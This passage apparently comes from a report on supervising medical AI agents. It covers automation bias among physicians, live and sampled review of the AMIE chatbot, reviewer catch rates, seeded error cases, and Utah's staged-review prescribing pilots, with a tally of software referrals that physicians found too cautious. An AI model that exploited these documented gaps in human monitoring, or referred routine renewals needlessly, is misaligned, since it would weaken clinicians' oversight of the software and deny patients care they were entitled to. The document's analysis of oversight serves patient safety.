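This does not prove that the citations caused the mistakes. Chanda and colleagues had no group that saw CORA's answers without sources, and some physicians may have found a citation supportive because the answer had already convinced them. The second row also covers only 48 decisions. But the physicians had examined each source and still gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases, so asking clinicians to check citations is weak protection.

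Clinicians and software can also make the same mistake independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a randomised study of this. When the AI suggested a wrong diagnosis, physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%) if they saw the suggestion and in 19 of 47 (40.4%) if they did not. The difference was not statistically significant, and the second rate suggests that many of the errors that look like overreliance on the AI would have happened anyway.

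Changing the form of the explanation has not clearly improved diagnostic accuracy. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 22 general practitioners each diagnosed 40 lung cases with help from an AI, whose explanation appeared as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. They trusted highlighted text most and found decision trees least tiring, but the format did not significantly affect their accuracy. They were right 97.5% of the time with a more reliable AI and 95.5% with a less reliable one, which left little room for any format to help. Every case came with an explanation, so the study did not test whether having one helps.

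Older studies had similar findings. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not restore their accuracy. Expertise may offer some protection. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes work by Xu and colleagues on skin diagnoses, in which explanations written by a language model made lay people more likely to accept wrong advice, while experienced physicians resisted it better.

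The best result for explanations comes from outside medicine. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. When they saw explanations from a language model, they recovered from 47.5% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 27.5% when they saw only the answer. They also agreed more often with its correct answers (89.2% against 62.5%).

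A likely reason for the difference is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to check an argument, whereas a clinician who reads that the patient has no chest pain can't check this from the rationale. Explanations for clinicians are therefore more likely to help if they direct them to the evidence.

### Reasons or results

One could argue that an agent's results matter more than its reasons. Doctors gave aspirin for more than seventy years before researchers worked out in 1971 how it relieves pain. A participant in Schneider and colleagues' focus groups said of software for surgery, "as a patient, I am primarily interested in the results." On this view, a service should focus on measuring missed emergencies and false alarms, since a persuasive rationale may only make clinicians trust a bad agent.

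The argument for explanation is that test results are averages, while the clinician has to decide about one patient. An agent that catches 95% of emergencies still misses one in twenty, and the clinician can't tell from the test results which one. If the agent has recorded the 58-year-old's chest tightness as "no chest pain", a clinician who can open the original message can quickly spot the mistake.

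A service should be allowed to use the agent only if it performs well in testing, however well it explains its decisions. For decisions about an individual patient, the clinician needs the evidence behind each of the agent's claims. The model's own account of its reasoning is less valuable than test results or evidence, because clinicians can't tell whether it reflects how the model reached its decision and may find it convincing when it is wrong.

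### The reasons shown to the physician

The handover note covers what has happened and what the clinician needs to decide. A second view, one click away, shows why the agent assessed the case as it did. Clicking any timestamp in the right-hand column opens the patient's exact words or plays the few seconds of the call in which the finding occurred.

| Question | Answer for the 58-year-old |
|---|---|
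| Why is this an emergency? | A fixed rule for diabetes with indigestion, nausea and sweating applied at 23:38 |
| What supports a heart attack? | Diabetes (medical record), sweating (23:38), ache in the jaw (23:47) |
| What counts against it? | Only weak evidence: speaks in full sentences (23:42) |
| What else could it be? | Acid reflux, which explains the sweating and the jaw less well. Low blood sugar is unlikely with a reading of 9.1 mmol/L (23:45) |
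| What would change the urgency? | Nothing the patient can do at home. Hospital doctors can reassess after repeated ECGs and blood tests |

The first answer is a faithful explanation because the software applied that rule and logged the time. The language model generated the comparison of heart attack and reflux, so the screen should label it as the model's argument.

Before the clinician sees the assessment, the software should check that the words quoted to support each claim appear in the transcript. If they don't, it should remove the claim and mark the gap. It can also test what would change the assessment by rerunning the model with a finding removed or altered, which is safer than asking the model to predict its own behaviour.

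The order in which the software shows information may also matter. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes reducing overreliance by getting users to consider the evidence themselves or by helping them understand how reliable the system is. For a case that can wait, the software can show the findings first and reveal the agent's diagnosis after the clinician has entered their own. This offers only partial protection, because the physicians in Chanda's study also committed to an answer first and still abandoned some correct ones. In an emergency, the clinician should see everything at once.

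Another weakness of links is that they can only lead to evidence the agent used. If the agent overlooked the message about the jaw, no claim would link to that message. The transcript should therefore highlight everything the patient reported that the agent's assessment doesn't mention, so the clinician can read those lines first.

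## How the distant clinician supervises the agent

Linked evidence and a highlighted transcript help only if a clinician looks at them in time. A service can have a clinician watch every conversation, approve every result before it takes effect, check every case afterwards, or check only a sample. The arrangements that catch the most mistakes also take the most clinician time, which the agent was meant to save.

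### What each kind of supervision can catch

Suppose a service sees 200 patients a day, each chat lasts 15 minutes, and a clinician needs three minutes to read a finished case (the numbers are invented).

| Supervision | Can prevent | Can only discover | Clinician time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live, one clinician per chat | Further harm, because the clinician can correct a message within seconds or take over | A wrong message the patient has already read | 50 hours |
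| Review before release | Wrong advice or a wrong prescription reaching the patient | Harm that happened during the wait | 10 hours |
| Review of every case after the fact | Slow harm, if the clinician reaches the patient in time | Advice the patient has already followed | 10 hours |
| Sampling, one case in 20 | Repeats of a common fault in later patients | Faults in the sampled cases | 30 minutes |

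A doctor watching the 58-year-old's chat live could call an ambulance even if the emergency rule had failed, but one who read it the next morning could only find out what had gone wrong. If doctors review only a sample of chats, there is a 95% chance that nobody would read this one.

Some services fall between these types. Brodeur and colleagues mention that a physician must rate every reply from Alan Health's chatbot Mo within 15 minutes. If the reply has already gone out, a 15-minute wait is short enough to correct advice about a rash but slow for a possible heart attack. The team behind Therabot, a mental-health chatbot, monitored all its responses and contacted patients after an inappropriate one. Hippocratic AI restricts its agents to low-risk, non-diagnostic tasks and has them hand over to nurses.

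Reviewing a random sample of cases takes little of a clinician's time, but it is slow to reveal a rare fault. Suppose a software update makes the agent mishandle 1% of cases, and a reviewer reads ten random cases a day and recognises 60% of the errors in them. The reviewer would need to read about 500 cases, which would take 50 days, for a 95% chance of noticing at least one of these errors. If the agent handles 200 cases a day, it would have mishandled about 100 patients by then.

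### A doctor watching every chat in Boston

The Boston study of AMIE used live supervision throughout. Brodeur and colleagues ran it at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center between April and November 2025. Adults who had booked an urgent appointment for a single complaint chatted with AMIE from home up to five days beforehand. AMIE took a history and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. The doctor at the appointment received the transcript and a summary.

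Seven board-certified specialists in internal medicine took turns as supervisors. The patient shared their screen on a video call, and the supervisor watched with camera and microphone off. The supervisor had to stop the chat in any of four situations:

- There was an immediate concern that the patient would harm themselves or someone else.
- The interaction with AMIE caused the patient significant emotional distress.
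- The supervisor saw a potential for clinical harm in the conversation.
- The patient asked to end the session.

After each chat, the supervisor spoke to the patient and corrected any errors. The researchers began with a pilot of ten patients, then paused recruitment and read all the transcripts to check that the supervision was working. They made no changes to the protocol afterwards.

Of the 114 patients who started a chat, 100 finished it, and 98 of those attended their appointment. The supervisors never stopped a chat under the four criteria. According to the first published account, from March 2026, they made remarks to patients three times. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, which the patient did not have. Another explained when the patient should seek emergency care. A third corrected AMIE's statement that an operation was upcoming, because the patient had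 already had it.

The version published in *The Lancet* in October gives a higher count. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports one hallucination (an invented statement) and five clinical clarifications. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats. Depending on the count, supervisors found something to correct or add in 3% to 6% of chats that met no criterion for stopping. A service that counts only its emergency stops would have no record of these corrections and additions.

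AMIE ranked the patient's final diagnosis first in 55 of the 98 cases (56%), among its top three in 73 (75%), and among its top seven in 88 (90%). A list of seven diagnoses can remind a doctor of a possibility, but it is much less useful to a patient deciding alone what to do that night.

Other doctors compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of the primary care clinicians, without being told which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses (p = 0.6) or in the appropriateness (p = 0.1) and safety (p = 1.0) of the plans. They rated the clinicians' plans as more practical (p = 0.003) and more cost-effective (p = 0.004). The clinicians had the advantage of being able to examine the patient, open the medical record and read AMIE's transcript. Neither patients nor clinicians saw AMIE's treatment plans, so the study did not test the effects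 of following them.

### What the zero stops do and don't establish

Zero stops in 100 chats is encouraging, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). At 200 patients a day, that rate would mean six stops a day.

The patients were also a selected group. They spoke English, already belonged to the practice and had a laptop or desktop computer. Clinic staff had ruled out emergencies, and the researchers excluded pregnancy and mental-health complaints. The 58-year-old would not have met these criteria. People over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent visits during the study, but about half of the participants were under 50. Nobody in the study went on to emergency care, so it did not test whether AMIE or its supervisors would recognise someone who needed it.

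Patients also knew that a doctor was watching, which may have made them more cooperative. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much AMIE improves on normal care, as Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) acknowledge in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study.

The clinician at the appointment was meant to provide a second check, but could not always do so. Clinicians returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits, and in 16 of these they said they had been unable to review the transcript or summary beforehand. AMIE was not connected to the clinic's record system, so staff had to email the documents. Clinicians who did read them found them helpful in 33 of 44 cases, and in 25 they thought the chat had definitely or probably changed what they did. One clinician rated the preparation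 somewhat harmful. According to Libnanews, the concern was that AMIE's mention of lymphoma, a cancer, might have made the patient anxious.

The study provides little evidence about what supervision is like as a daily job. Seven supervisors shared 100 chats over about seven months, or roughly 14 each. In interviews, they said they mostly observed once the patient had connected. A doctor who watched 14 chats every day, almost all of them uneventful, might well be less attentive by the second week.

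### Ten hours of review for 200 cases

Since few services can afford to have a doctor follow every chat, most will probably have reviewers read cases after they finish. At three minutes each, 200 cases a day take ten hours to review. Suppose the agent makes a significant error in 4% of those cases, or eight a day, and reviewers catch 60% of the errors. An average of 3.2 errors a day then get through, which is 1.6% of all cases.

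This assumes that reviewers never introduce an error into a correct case. If they wrongly changed 2.5% of the other 192 cases, they would add 4.8 errors, as many as they removed, and the ten hours would not reduce the total number of errors. This is plausible because doctors' edits to g-AMIE's notes made the diagnosis worse more often than better.

Reviewing also becomes less rewarding as the agent improves. Reviewers spend about two hours for every error they catch when the error rate is 4%, and more than eight hours when it is 1%. By then they have good reason to trust the agent, which makes it harder to read each case carefully.

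Reviewers who fall behind can catch up by spending one minute on each case. The day's work then takes three hours and twenty minutes, but if the share of errors they catch drops to 30%, 5.6 errors get through. The service's records would still show that a clinician had approved every case, and that clinician may get the blame for any that went wrong.

### Physicians who received wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included training in how to evaluate the models' output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the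 physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

| Measure | Correct recommendations | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These are averages over all six cases. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about twice the average. Physicians could choose whether to look at the recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

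The trial had no group working without AI, so some of the gap may come from missing out on good advice rather than being misled by bad advice. However, half of the recommendations in the second group were wrong, which gave those physicians far more chances to become suspicious than a reviewer who sees one error in 25 cases.

A rough estimate from Chanda and colleagues' study of skin-disease questions is that physicians finished with the right answer in about a third of the decisions where the AI was wrong (31 of 92). When the physician had first answered correctly, they kept the right answer in 31 of 48 decisions (65%). The published counts imply another 44 decisions in which the physician was also wrong at first, and none of these ended with the right answer.

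This isn't quite the same as a catch rate, because a reviewer may reject bad advice without knowing the right answer. The questions the AI got wrong were probably also harder than average. Still, the result suggests that 60% may be optimistic. If reviewers caught only a third of the errors in the example above, more than five of the eight would get through each day.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists examined lung tissue with and without AI. The AI's displayed answer was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, but the researchers counted only 12 (0.2% of the total) in which a pathologist did harm by adopting a wrong answer. This is probably because the pathologists could examine the tissue themselves. A distant clinician reviewing an agent's case often has only what the agent asked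 and recorded, so they cannot notice a symptom it never asked about.

Human review does not always improve the software's decisions. *AI Consilium* summarises a 2025 trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians with GPT-4 made better treatment decisions than physicians without it, but took longer and did not necessarily outperform GPT-4 working alone. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones leave less for a reviewer to improve.

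### Losing track of the agent's patients

A clinician who shares a workload with an agent also has to keep track of what it is doing. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) studied this in a simulated pandemic. Seven people with healthcare experience, some of them Red Cross volunteers, had to send each patient home, to a ward or to intensive care. Beds were scarce, and patients got worse while they waited. The participants first worked alone, then with an agent in three arrangements.

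In the first arrangement, the agent gave advice and the human made every decision. Participants liked this best, but many took disagreement with the agent as a sign that they should change their minds. One reasoned that "all those other doctors probably know best," although the agent's advice came from the answers of ten non-experts.

In the second, the agent decided the routine cases itself and left moral dilemmas to the human, such as two patients who both needed the last bed. The human could take any patient back from the agent. Five participants said they found it hard to keep an overview. They felt they had to watch the agent's patients as well as their own, because each bed the agent filled was one they could no longer use. Others coped by trusting the agent and leaving its patients to it.

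In the third, the agent made every decision while the human watched and could ask for explanations, but could not intervene. Participants were uncomfortable with this and felt little responsibility for the decisions. Two rarely read the explanations, and one of them said that reading an explanation meant missing three other patients.

The experiment was small and qualitative, all participants went through the arrangements in the same order, and the agent followed a few simple rules. Today's agents are far more capable, but the number of patients a person can follow at once has not changed. The problem would also arise in remote care. If an agent gives tonight's last urgent appointment to a patient with a cough, the clinician needs to know before promising it to somebody else.

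Supervisors may also lose the skills they need for the job. A doctor who only reviews an agent's interviews gets less practice in taking a history, and may become worse at noticing what is missing from one. The best-known evidence comes from Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who studied colonoscopies done without AI at four endoscopy centres in Poland. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of them before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed to the drop, and spotting a growth is a different skill from interviewing a patient. Even so, a service can protect its reviewers' skills fairly easily by having them see some patients without the agent every week.

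### Making review work better

One remedy is to have clinicians form their own judgement before they see the agent's. The physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues did this and still abandoned some of their correct answers. The order may have helped somewhat, but the study had no group that saw the AI's answer first for comparison. *AI Consilium* also cites a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, in which AI improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Answering first takes clinicians extra time, so a service might reserve it for cases where a mistake would be serious.

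Warnings about individual cases have better support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians trained to use AI diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test, and a traffic light with an accuracy rating for each recommendation. The rating averaged scores from three language models of different families. Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without them (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

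The physicians received both cues together, so it isn't clear which one helped. The traffic light may also work less well in practice than in the trial, because researchers had planted the errors, and other models can probably detect a planted error more easily than one they would make themselves. If all the models share a mistake, a green light could make a reviewer less careful.

Seeded test cases are finished cases with a known error that the service mixes into the reviewers' queue. They measure the share of errors reviewers catch, which the service would otherwise have to guess, and give reviewers a reason to expect errors. A precise estimate requires a fair number of cases. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. If they catch 60 of 100, the range is 50% to 70%. The two trials with deliberate errors show that this method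 can measure how well physicians catch errors, but they did not test whether it keeps reviewers alert for months. The software must prevent planted cases from triggering real prescriptions or taking reviewers away from emergencies.

Workload caps reduce the time pressure on reviewers. If a reviewer may check at most 60 cases a day, which takes three hours, then 200 cases need four reviewers. When only two are on duty, the agent should accept fewer patients and direct the rest to another service, so that the reviewers don't have to read faster to get through the extra cases. None of these trials tested a cap, so a service will have to use its judgement to set one until it has measured how the share of errors its reviewers catch changes over a shift.

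A service can also concentrate its reviewers' time on the riskiest cases. Suppose the software selects 50 of the 200 cases, these contain six of the eight errors, and reviewers catch 80% of those errors by spending six minutes on each case. They would catch 4.8 errors in five hours, as many as they caught in ten hours by reading everything. The selection should depend on facts such as age, number of medicines and unanswered red-flag questions, because the agent's own confidence was a poor guide in Boston. Reviewers should also read a random sample of the other 150 cases, since the software may have missed dangerous ones.

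Supervisors need the power to stop the whole service as well as a single chat. If a reviewer finds that the agent has invented the same allergy in three notes in one morning, the fault probably affects many patients. The reviewer should be able to suspend the agent at once without asking a manager, and someone else should investigate before it restarts. The service also needs a plan for patients who are mid-chat when the agent is suspended, such as transferring them to a nurse line.

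Supervision should become stricter whenever the agent changes. After 50 chats in Boston, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies were slow. They expected little loss of quality, and a doctor was watching every chat. A service that had moved to reviewing only a sample of chats would have had much less protection, so it should return to reviewing every case until the new version has its own track record. Utah's prescribing pilots relax review in stages, and a service can reverse those stages when its agent changes.

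### Included Health's daily review and its unfinished trial

Included Health, a US company that provides care by video and chat, tried a version of this on a larger scale in a seven-week pilot of an assistant that answers patients' health questions (Included Health, 2026). The software classifies questions as standard, high-risk or emergency. It answers routine questions itself and passes riskier ones to clinicians. The company gave the assistant to half of its patients, and staff reviewed every clinical interaction daily.

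The company reports that unnecessary handovers for standard-risk questions fell by 65%, that safety remained high, and that patients were about as satisfied as a comparison group. Its announcement of the results, which appeared in *NEJM Catalyst*, omits the number of interactions, the number of errors, and the length of the daily reviews. The clinicians may therefore have spent some or all of the time they saved on checking the assistant. Daily review is a sensible precaution for a new service, but a patient with a possible heart attack still depends on the software to classify the risk correctly at once.

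A randomised study could show whether a supervised agent improves on ordinary care. *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026) announced one by Google and Included Health in February 2026. It compares Google's conversational AI with standard clinical practice in virtual care, using consenting patients from across the United States. Google has since reported that the study is under way, but no results had appeared by early December 2026. The announcement doesn't specify how clinicians will supervise the agent. If a doctor watches every chat, as in Boston, a good result would not show that the agent is safe in a service where one doctor reads 200 cases a day.

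## Prescribing and treating within fixed limits

When doctors can't read every case, a service can limit the harm from mistakes in unread cases by restricting what the agent may decide. The agent makes only a few kinds of decisions, which are usually straightforward and rarely cause lasting harm, and a clinician makes the rest. For example, the agent may be allowed to renew a blood-pressure tablet that a patient has taken for years, but a clinician must decide whether the 58-year-old with a suspected heart attack should take tonight's insulin.

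### What the agent's permission has to specify

The permission must be precise enough for software to check each part of it.

| Part of the permission | What it settles | Example from Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible patients | Whom the agent may treat | Adults with mild to moderate acne |
| Closed list of drugs and actions | What the agent may do | Renew a listed drug at the same dose for 30, 60 or 90 days |
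| Exclusions | Who is too much at risk despite being eligible | Pregnant or breastfeeding patients |
| Identity and record checks | Whether the patient and the prescription are genuine | Identity check, photo of the pill bottle, pharmacy record |
| Validation | Whether this particular action obeys every rule | Software check before anything reaches a pharmacy |
| Compulsory referral | Who decides when a rule fails | Physician licensed in the state |

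A closed list names the only drugs the agent may prescribe. A list of forbidden drugs would let the agent prescribe any dangerous drug that nobody had thought to include. The lists in Utah's renewal pilots range from roughly 20 to 200 drugs, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy, and none includes a controlled substance (a drug the law restricts because people may misuse it). A list's length is a poor guide to its risk, since one blood thinner can do more harm than many vitamins. August AI's renewal pilot lists about 148 drugs and will start with the lower-risk ones, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*.

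Non-drug treatment can have the same kind of limits. Expect Fitness uses a questionnaire to draft home exercise plans for women with pelvic-floor problems, and physical therapists review the plans in the first phase, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

### How Doctronic renews a prescription

Doctronic's chatbot answers health questions and can connect patients with the company's doctors by video. In its Utah pilot, it may only renew prescriptions that a licensed clinician has already written. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025 despite its title, sets out the procedure:

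1. The chatbot tells patients that they are dealing with AI, how the company will use their data, and how to complain to the state. Patients must acknowledge this before they continue.
2. An outside service verifies the patient's identity. This also stops someone from opening several accounts to collect extra refills.
3. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Software reads the drug and dose and compares the name with the verified identity.
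4. Doctronic queries Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records. If there is a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a physician.
5. The chatbot asks about the drug and how the patient takes it, the reason for it, whether it works, side effects, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests, allergies, and current symptoms.
6. The software compares the answers with clinical guidelines and either proposes a renewal or refers the case to a physician. It may not change the dose.
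7. The pharmacist receives a prescription marked as coming from an AI system and can send it back to a Doctronic physician.

The patient can ask for a human reviewer at any point, and must see a clinician after a limited number of refills.

The third step has a weakness: if the software can't identify the patient or read the label, it gives them an email address for technical support. A patient with two days' supply left of metoprolol, a heart medicine on Doctronic's list that can be dangerous to stop suddenly, needs a physician or pharmacist at that moment. The agent should offer one without being asked.

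Under the original terms, a physician would approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it went to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians would check every renewal after it went to the pharmacy. They would then check 5–10% of renewals each month. The agreement lists measures to track, such as how often physicians agree with the software, but sets no required level for any of them.

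### What a pharmacy record leaves out

A pharmacy record shows which drugs a patient has collected. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists information the record may lack, including kidney tests, a new diagnosis, a past allergic reaction, and a hospital doctor's decision to stop a drug whose prescription still looks active.

The office considered letting Doctronic renew a drug only if it could retrieve the patient's full health record or the patient agreed to a free video visit. It decided against this partly because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to take one of these steps and that it record the reason when they decline. According to the memorandum, pharmacists in most states, including Utah, may already give emergency refills on the basis of a pharmacy record.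 The memorandum also cites an estimate that links about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed.

These are good reasons to make renewals easier, but the comparison with pharmacists is weaker, as is partly conceded in the memorandum. A local pharmacist may know the patient, and missing information matters most in long-term treatment, which Doctronic handles. According to the memorandum, Doctronic's list already leaves out the drugs for which a full record matters most, but the list in the signed agreement includes metformin for diabetes and levothyroxine for thyroid disease, and doctors normally monitor both with blood tests.

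Utah's Medical Licensing Board raised a similar objection. KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* reports that 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot, saying that renewals require fresh clinical judgement and that the state should have consulted them first.

Alan Smith, the family physician who heads the board, told the Associated Press that patients' conditions have often changed when he sees them after six months. He gave the example of blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. The state refused to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued that the pilot was safe because a physician was still approving every renewal. That was reasonable for the first phase, but the board's clinical concern applies mostly to later phases, when a renewal can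 reach the patient before any physician has seen it.

The state changed the drug list, removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills. The memorandum also proposed extra rules for riskier drugs that stayed on the list. Before each refill of the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban or the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel, the chatbot would ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke, new painkillers and planned operations, and any "yes" would send the case to a physician. Patients would also need current laboratory results and regular physician visits. The proposal doesn't name ticagrelor, which works much like clopidogrel and was also on the list. Rules that cover a whole class of drugs would avoid such gaps.

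Suppose the 58-year-old is stable six months after the heart attack and asks a service with these rules for four refills:

| Request | What the service should do |
|---|---|
| Atorvastatin for cholesterol, same dose | Renew it if the answers raise no concern |
| Clopidogrel, but the patient mentions black stools | Start an emergency handover for possible bleeding; a physician decides whether the patient keeps taking it |
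| Insulin | Refer to a physician, because the list excludes injections |
| Ibuprofen, prescribed before the heart attack | Refer to a physician, because it raises the risk of bleeding with clopidogrel and may be harmful after a heart attack |

The ibuprofen is the hardest of the four for software to catch because it is on Doctronic's list and the pharmacy record may still show a valid prescription. The agent has to notice the newer drugs and ask what has happened since the doctor prescribed the ibuprofen.

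### What agreement with clinicians shows

Before the pilot, Doctronic compared its software's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of board-certified clinicians in 500 consecutive urgent-care video or phone consultations (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025, *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor*). A language model judged whether they matched without being told which came from the software, and human experts also reviewed cases. The top diagnosis matched in 81% of cases and the treatment plan in 99.2%. Where the diagnoses differed, the experts preferred the software's in 36.1% of those cases and the clinician's in 9.3%, and rated the rest as equivalent.

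These figures imply that the diagnoses differed in about 95 cases but the treatments in only four, so at least 91 patients had two different diagnoses and matching treatments. That can be sensible, because rest and fluids suit several viral infections, but it may also mean that the test for a match was loose.

Agreement also doesn't establish that a treatment was right, because the clinician and the software could both recommend an unnecessary antibiotic. The study compared decisions and didn't measure whether patients recovered. Doctronic's chief executive and one of its founders co-wrote the study, so the company was assessing its own product.

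Most importantly, the study tested a different task from the one in Utah. In urgent care, the software has to find a diagnosis and a treatment, whereas in a renewal it has to find any reason not to continue an existing treatment. As in triage, a high overall score can hide the dangerous cases. If 95% of requests are appropriate, a program that approves every one reaches 95% agreement. A useful test therefore measures agreement separately for the requests that physicians would refuse.

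The pilot has produced more relevant figures. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the first five months as percentages, which would work out as follows for 1,000 requests:

| What the software did | What the physician thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed a renewal | Agreed | 655 |
| Proposed a renewal | Wanted more information, such as a laboratory result | 65 |
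| Referred the case | Agreed with the referral | 193 |
| Referred the case | Found the referral too cautious | 87 |

Without prior review, the 65 renewals in the second row would have gone straight to a pharmacy. Most might have done no harm. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic rated the disagreements as minor-to-moderate risk at most in its analyses. But physicians based their judgement only on the information the software had gathered.

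The state has since made it harder for Doctronic to leave the first phase. Each group of medicines now needs 250 filled prescriptions of its own, and the Utah Office of AI Policy must still approve the move. The Associated Press reported in July that the company expected to switch to fully automated refills soon. The pilot's original term ended in October 2026. The state's FAQ page describes any continuation as a separate decision and mentions no extension.

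### Nolla's acne prescriptions

In Nolla Health's pilot, the software also makes the diagnosis and starts the treatment. Patients answer medical questions for 10 to 15 minutes and photograph their face in different lighting. The software scores the acne, checks the answers for exclusions, and chooses from eight creams and gels. It follows up every week and refers patients who aren't improving to a clinician.

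Nolla's permission is much narrower than Doctronic's. Its drug list includes tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid but no pills. The software must block or refer anyone who is under 18, has severe acne, or has organs that don't work properly. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* also lists a weakened immune system as an exclusion. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla may offer only what its proposal describes, and all parties must sign any amendment.

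Physician review decreases in three stages. The review rules below come from the state, and the patient numbers from HealthDay (2026).

| Stage | Patients | Review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two independent physicians approve every prescription before it goes out |
| 2 | Next 400 | Physicians review prescriptions every week, after they have gone out |
| 3 | All later patients | Physicians check at least 10% each month, plus every adverse event or disagreement |

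To leave the first stage, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement with physicians and no missed hard stops, the rules that force the software to stop and refer. The state requires this "across hundreds of cases", so the first stage may include more than 100 patients. Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that the second stage would cover about 500 patients, rather than 400. That may be a running total, since NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* puts the start of the third stage at 500 prescriptions.

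Nolla's chief executive argues that the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and that some of the drugs are already available without a prescription. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, doubts that AI can meet the standards for practising medicine on its own. The company's argument is fairly strong for these drugs, but the greater danger is probably that the patient doesn't have acne. A mild cream does little direct harm to a patient with skin cancer, but it can delay the diagnosis by months. A short list of treatments doesn't limit which diseases patients bring to the app, so the tests should include photographs of conditions that resemble acne.

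Nolla reports more than 96% agreement with doctors in its internal tests. That figure would be more informative with data on how often two doctors agree with each other and how serious the disagreements in the tests were. A disagreement could be as minor as choosing a gel instead of a cream or as serious as overlooking a pregnancy.

### What 100 or 500 patients can prove

If the true rate of serious events is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, the highest rate still reasonably compatible with seeing no events.

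| Patients without a serious event | Serious events could still affect up to |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |

A rate of 0.6% would mean 60 serious events among 10,000 patients. Decades of use make such a rate very unlikely for acne creams, so 500 patients may be enough, but it would be quite plausible for blood thinners. The first row shows why the change to Doctronic's terms matters. If 3% of the first 250 patients had asked for blood thinners, the state would have had only about eight such patients to judge by.

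Reviewing 100 prescriptions also gives only a rough estimate of whether software meets the 95% threshold. If physicians agree with 95 of them, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. Software with a true rate of 90% would have a 6% chance of passing, and software with a true rate of exactly 95% would fail 38% of the time. If the weaker software could try five times with new sets of 100 patients, its chance of passing at least once would rise to 26%. The terms of the agreement should therefore fix the number of attempts in advance. If physicians agreed with 475 of 500 prescriptions, the range for the true rate would narrow to about 93% to 97%.

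The strength of a "no missed hard stops" result depends on how many patients should have triggered one. If only three of the first 100 patients are pregnant and the software stops for all three, it could still miss more than half of pregnant patients in the long run. Developers can supplement these few patients with several hundred constructed cases that describe pregnancy in different ways, including indirectly, such as by mentioning a missed period.

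Before moving on, the service should follow a set number of patients for the full length of their treatment. If 100 patients sign up in the first week, physicians could approve all their prescriptions before anyone knows whether the creams worked. A 90-day renewal can also cause harm long after a physician has reviewed it.

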